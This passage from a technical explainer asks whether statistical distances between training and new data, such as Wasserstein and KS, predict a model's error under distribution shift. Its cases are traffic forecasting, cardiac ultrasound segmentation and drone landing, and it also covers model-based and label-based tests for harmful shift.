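(ax + b − a m(x) − b) / (a s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x),

the same as before. The network g therefore gives the same output, and converting back gives

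f(ax + b) = a s(x) g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + a m(x) + b = a f(x) + b.

The forecast moves exactly as the data did. A small example shows the effect on the error.

| Traffic | Recent counts | Forecast | Actual next count | Error | W1 from original counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 60, 80 | 100 | 104 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 added | 1,040, 1,060, 1,080 | 1,100 | 1,104 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Halved | 20, 30, 40 | 50 | 52 | 2 | 30 |

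Adding a constant to the traffic can make W1 arbitrarily large without changing the error. Halving the traffic produces a substantial W1 but halves the absolute error. Both results hold only if the correct answer shifts or scales with the inputs, as it does here. For example, a road that stays quiet is no harder to forecast than a busy one with the same pattern.

The released models behave as the proof implies. When Bishi and colleagues doubled every reading in a real window, Chronos-2's forecasts doubled exactly. Adding 1,000 to every reading changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding.

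But the proof cannot be the whole explanation, because calculating the distances on standardised windows, which removes differences in level and scale, did not fix the problem. Over the 18 combinations of model and setting, the correlation between distance and the change in error was −0.56 for W1 and −0.44 for KS. These distances still ignore the order of the readings, which a forecaster depends on. For example, Saturday traffic can have much the same counts as weekday traffic, but at different hours.

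Bishi and colleagues limit their conclusion to traffic data and these two forecasters. They do not rule out that another severity measure, designed around the forecasting task, would work.

### Distances between whole datasets

They also cite a study with the opposite result. In *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) compared 30 datasets of electricity use, traffic, weather, web visits and other series, training forecasters on one dataset and testing them on others. The correlation between the forecasting loss and the distance from the training dataset to the test dataset was above 0.60.

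Bishi and colleagues suggest that differences in level and scale contribute strongly to distances between separate datasets. This can be only part of the reason, because Chen and colleagues first rescaled every dataset to run from 0 to 1. How Chen and colleagues measured distance may matter more. They cut each dataset into windows of 48 successive readings and applied the W2 formula for normal distributions to the windows' means and covariances. Their distance therefore reflects how readings depend on earlier ones, while W1 on pooled readings does not. Variability may also explain some of the correlation, because a dataset that fluctuates more can be both further from a steady one and harder to forecast.

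*DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared several distances between time-series datasets with actual forecasting errors. No single distance was reliable across tasks, and the best one depended on the model and the task. Their method combines the distances, using weights learned from errors already measured on some pairs of datasets. On new pairs, this raised the average correlation with error by about 10%. Because the method needs those measured errors, it can extend existing test results to new cases but cannot replace testing.

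Elyasi and colleagues looked at the same question with their six collections of heart ultrasound images. They trained one network on each of five collections to outline the heart's main pumping chamber, then tested each network on all six. They scored the outlines with the *Dice score*, which is 1 for perfect overlap with an expert's outline and 0 for none. They predicted the Dice score for each pair of collections from the average W1 over separate features, using a relation fitted to the other pairs. The table gives R², the share of the variation in Dice scores that the predictions explain. A negative value means the predictions were worse than a constant guess.

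| Features compared | R², all 15 pairs | R², without CAMUS |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed image measurements | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Whole-image measurements after brightness correction | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Features from a network trained to reconstruct images | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| Signals inside the outlining network | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The same distance explains almost five times as much when it compares signals inside the task network instead of hand-designed measurements. This fits the forecasting results, because a distance on raw data includes many differences that the model does not use.

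The last column shows how much depends on a single dataset, CAMUS, which looks unlike the others and is in all five of the pairs with the lowest Dice scores. Without it, only the outlining network's own signals retain much predictive value. A distance that separates one very different dataset from the rest may be of little use for ordering the others.

W1 is symmetric, so it also cannot show that transfer works better in one direction than the other. The network trained on CAMUS scored 0.51 on another collection, EchoNet-Dynamic, while the network trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS. Elyasi and colleagues therefore had to average the two scores.

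They had more success with a regression that predicted the loss of accuracy from up to 143 quantities, including the distance from each new image to its nearest neighbours in the training collection. R² was 0.61 for pairs of collections left out of the fitting. It was also 0.61 when the test collection was entirely new, but fell to 0.48 when the training collection was entirely new. The typical prediction was off by about 0.08 on the Dice scale, which is accurate enough to separate safe transfers from very poor ones, but not to choose between two similar collections.

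Part of the apparent difference between hospitals came from how the images were framed. A network trained on one small collection scored 0.30 on EchoNet-Dynamic. After the researchers cropped all the images to the fan-shaped area that the ultrasound covers, it scored 0.78.

### Shifts that do no harm

A test can clearly detect a shift that doesn't affect the model. Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. They trained a classifier on views between 0 and 175 degrees and tested it on views between 180 and 355 degrees. Their tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. They also found a harmless shift between MNIST's training and test sets.

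Similarly, although a simple classifier could identify which of the six ultrasound collections an image came from with 97% accuracy, averaged over the collections, the network trained on the Unity collection scored 0.91 on HMC-QU, compared with 0.92 on Unity's own test images.

Ginsberg and colleagues define *harmful covariate shift* as a change in the inputs that may weaken a model's ability to generalise. A model can generalise well beyond its training distribution because its designers have made it insensitive to differences that should not matter. For example, a network that processes every part of an image in the same way can recognise an object after it moves to a different part of the frame, even though the pixel distributions may change a lot. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on both the model and the data, so a distance computed from the two datasets alone cannot determine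 it.

### When distance followed error

In the studies where distance tracked error, the shift mostly made the task harder. Tonguz and Taschin moved one traffic mix further and further from the training mix. Along a single path like this, almost any distance measure will increase with the error, if the error increases at all. The off-peak shifts moved towards easier conditions, and larger distances went with smaller errors. Developers can often predict from knowledge of the task whether a shift will make it harder or easier (strong wind, for example, is harder than weak wind), and they should report this next to the distance.

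The choice of data to compare matters at least as much as the choice of distance formula. The distance worked best on windows that kept the order of readings and on signals inside the model, and worst on pooled raw readings. For the drone, the relevant quantity might be how quickly the wind changes in the last few seconds before landing, which a pooled set of wind speeds does not show.

The correlation between deviation and error also depends on how widely the compared data differ. It was high across whole datasets from different sources, some of which differed enormously, and weak or absent across conditions within one deployment. Ranking fifty scenarios from one operating domain is closer to comparing conditions within one deployment. The few most distant scenarios may deserve attention, but the order of moderately distant ones is poor evidence about their errors.

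### Using the model, or a few labels

If harm depends on the model, a test for harm should use the model. The disagreement test of Ginsberg and colleagues trains new models to agree with the original on the training data but contradict it on examples from the new conditions. They will rarely manage to contradict it if the training data determine the answer in those conditions. If the data leave the answer open, as with wind at 16 m/s for a drone trained at up to 6 m/s, many models that fit the training data equally well will give different answers. To put agreement on the training data first, the test gives each disagreement a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new examples, so contradicting the original on all of them counts for less than getting one training example right.

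The table shows how often a version of this test detected each of three shifts, with the false alarm rate held to 5%. The best result among seven other methods is in brackets.

| Shift | 10 new examples | 50 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 97% (42%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 45% (15%) | 100% (98%) |
| Photographs collected again in the same way | 35% (33%) | 92% (74%) |

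The test needs very little data and no correct answers for the new examples. However, all three shifts reduced the original model's accuracy, so the results show that the test is sensitive to harmful shifts, but not whether it also flags harmless ones. The test can also fail if the type of model is too simple. Straight-line models fitted to the same data will give similar predictions at 16 m/s even if the true relation bends upwards.

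Labeling a few of the new examples gives more direct evidence. Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to tell new data from old, pick the examples it most confidently calls new, and have someone label them. If the model does badly on these examples, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this method approximated overall accuracy well with 0.1% to 1% of the labels that a full test would need.

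Testing only the most unusual examples can exaggerate the error, though. Suppose 2% of a scenario's flights meet violent gusts, and the drone fails on half of those and on no others. The most unusual flights might show a failure rate of 50%, when the overall rate is 1%. Both figures are useful, but only a random sample of flights estimates the overall rate.

Dolin and colleagues recommend treating the shift and the loss of performance as two separate tests. The second has the null hypothesis

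M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after deployment and τ is the largest drop that its users can accept. Unlike a test for a shift, this one does not raise an alarm about a trivial change merely because the sample is large. A simpler version checks whether M₁ is above a fixed minimum. If the drone must land successfully on 90% of flights and the true rate has fallen to 85%, the developer needs about 250 labelled flights for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

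Average performance can still look stable when performance for one group has fallen sharply. Dolin and colleagues therefore also test whether the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correct predictions has changed.

Labels from each known condition can also show which model to use there. Bishi and colleagues compared the historical average, Chronos-2 and TimesFM on separate validation data for weekdays and weekends, then used the best for each: Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends. Although W1 had ranked weekends as the mildest of the three shifts, this reduced the average weekend error in San Diego to 21.6 vehicles, from 26.1 for Chronos-2 and 23.8 for TimesFM. Choosing the model required only the date and some past results.
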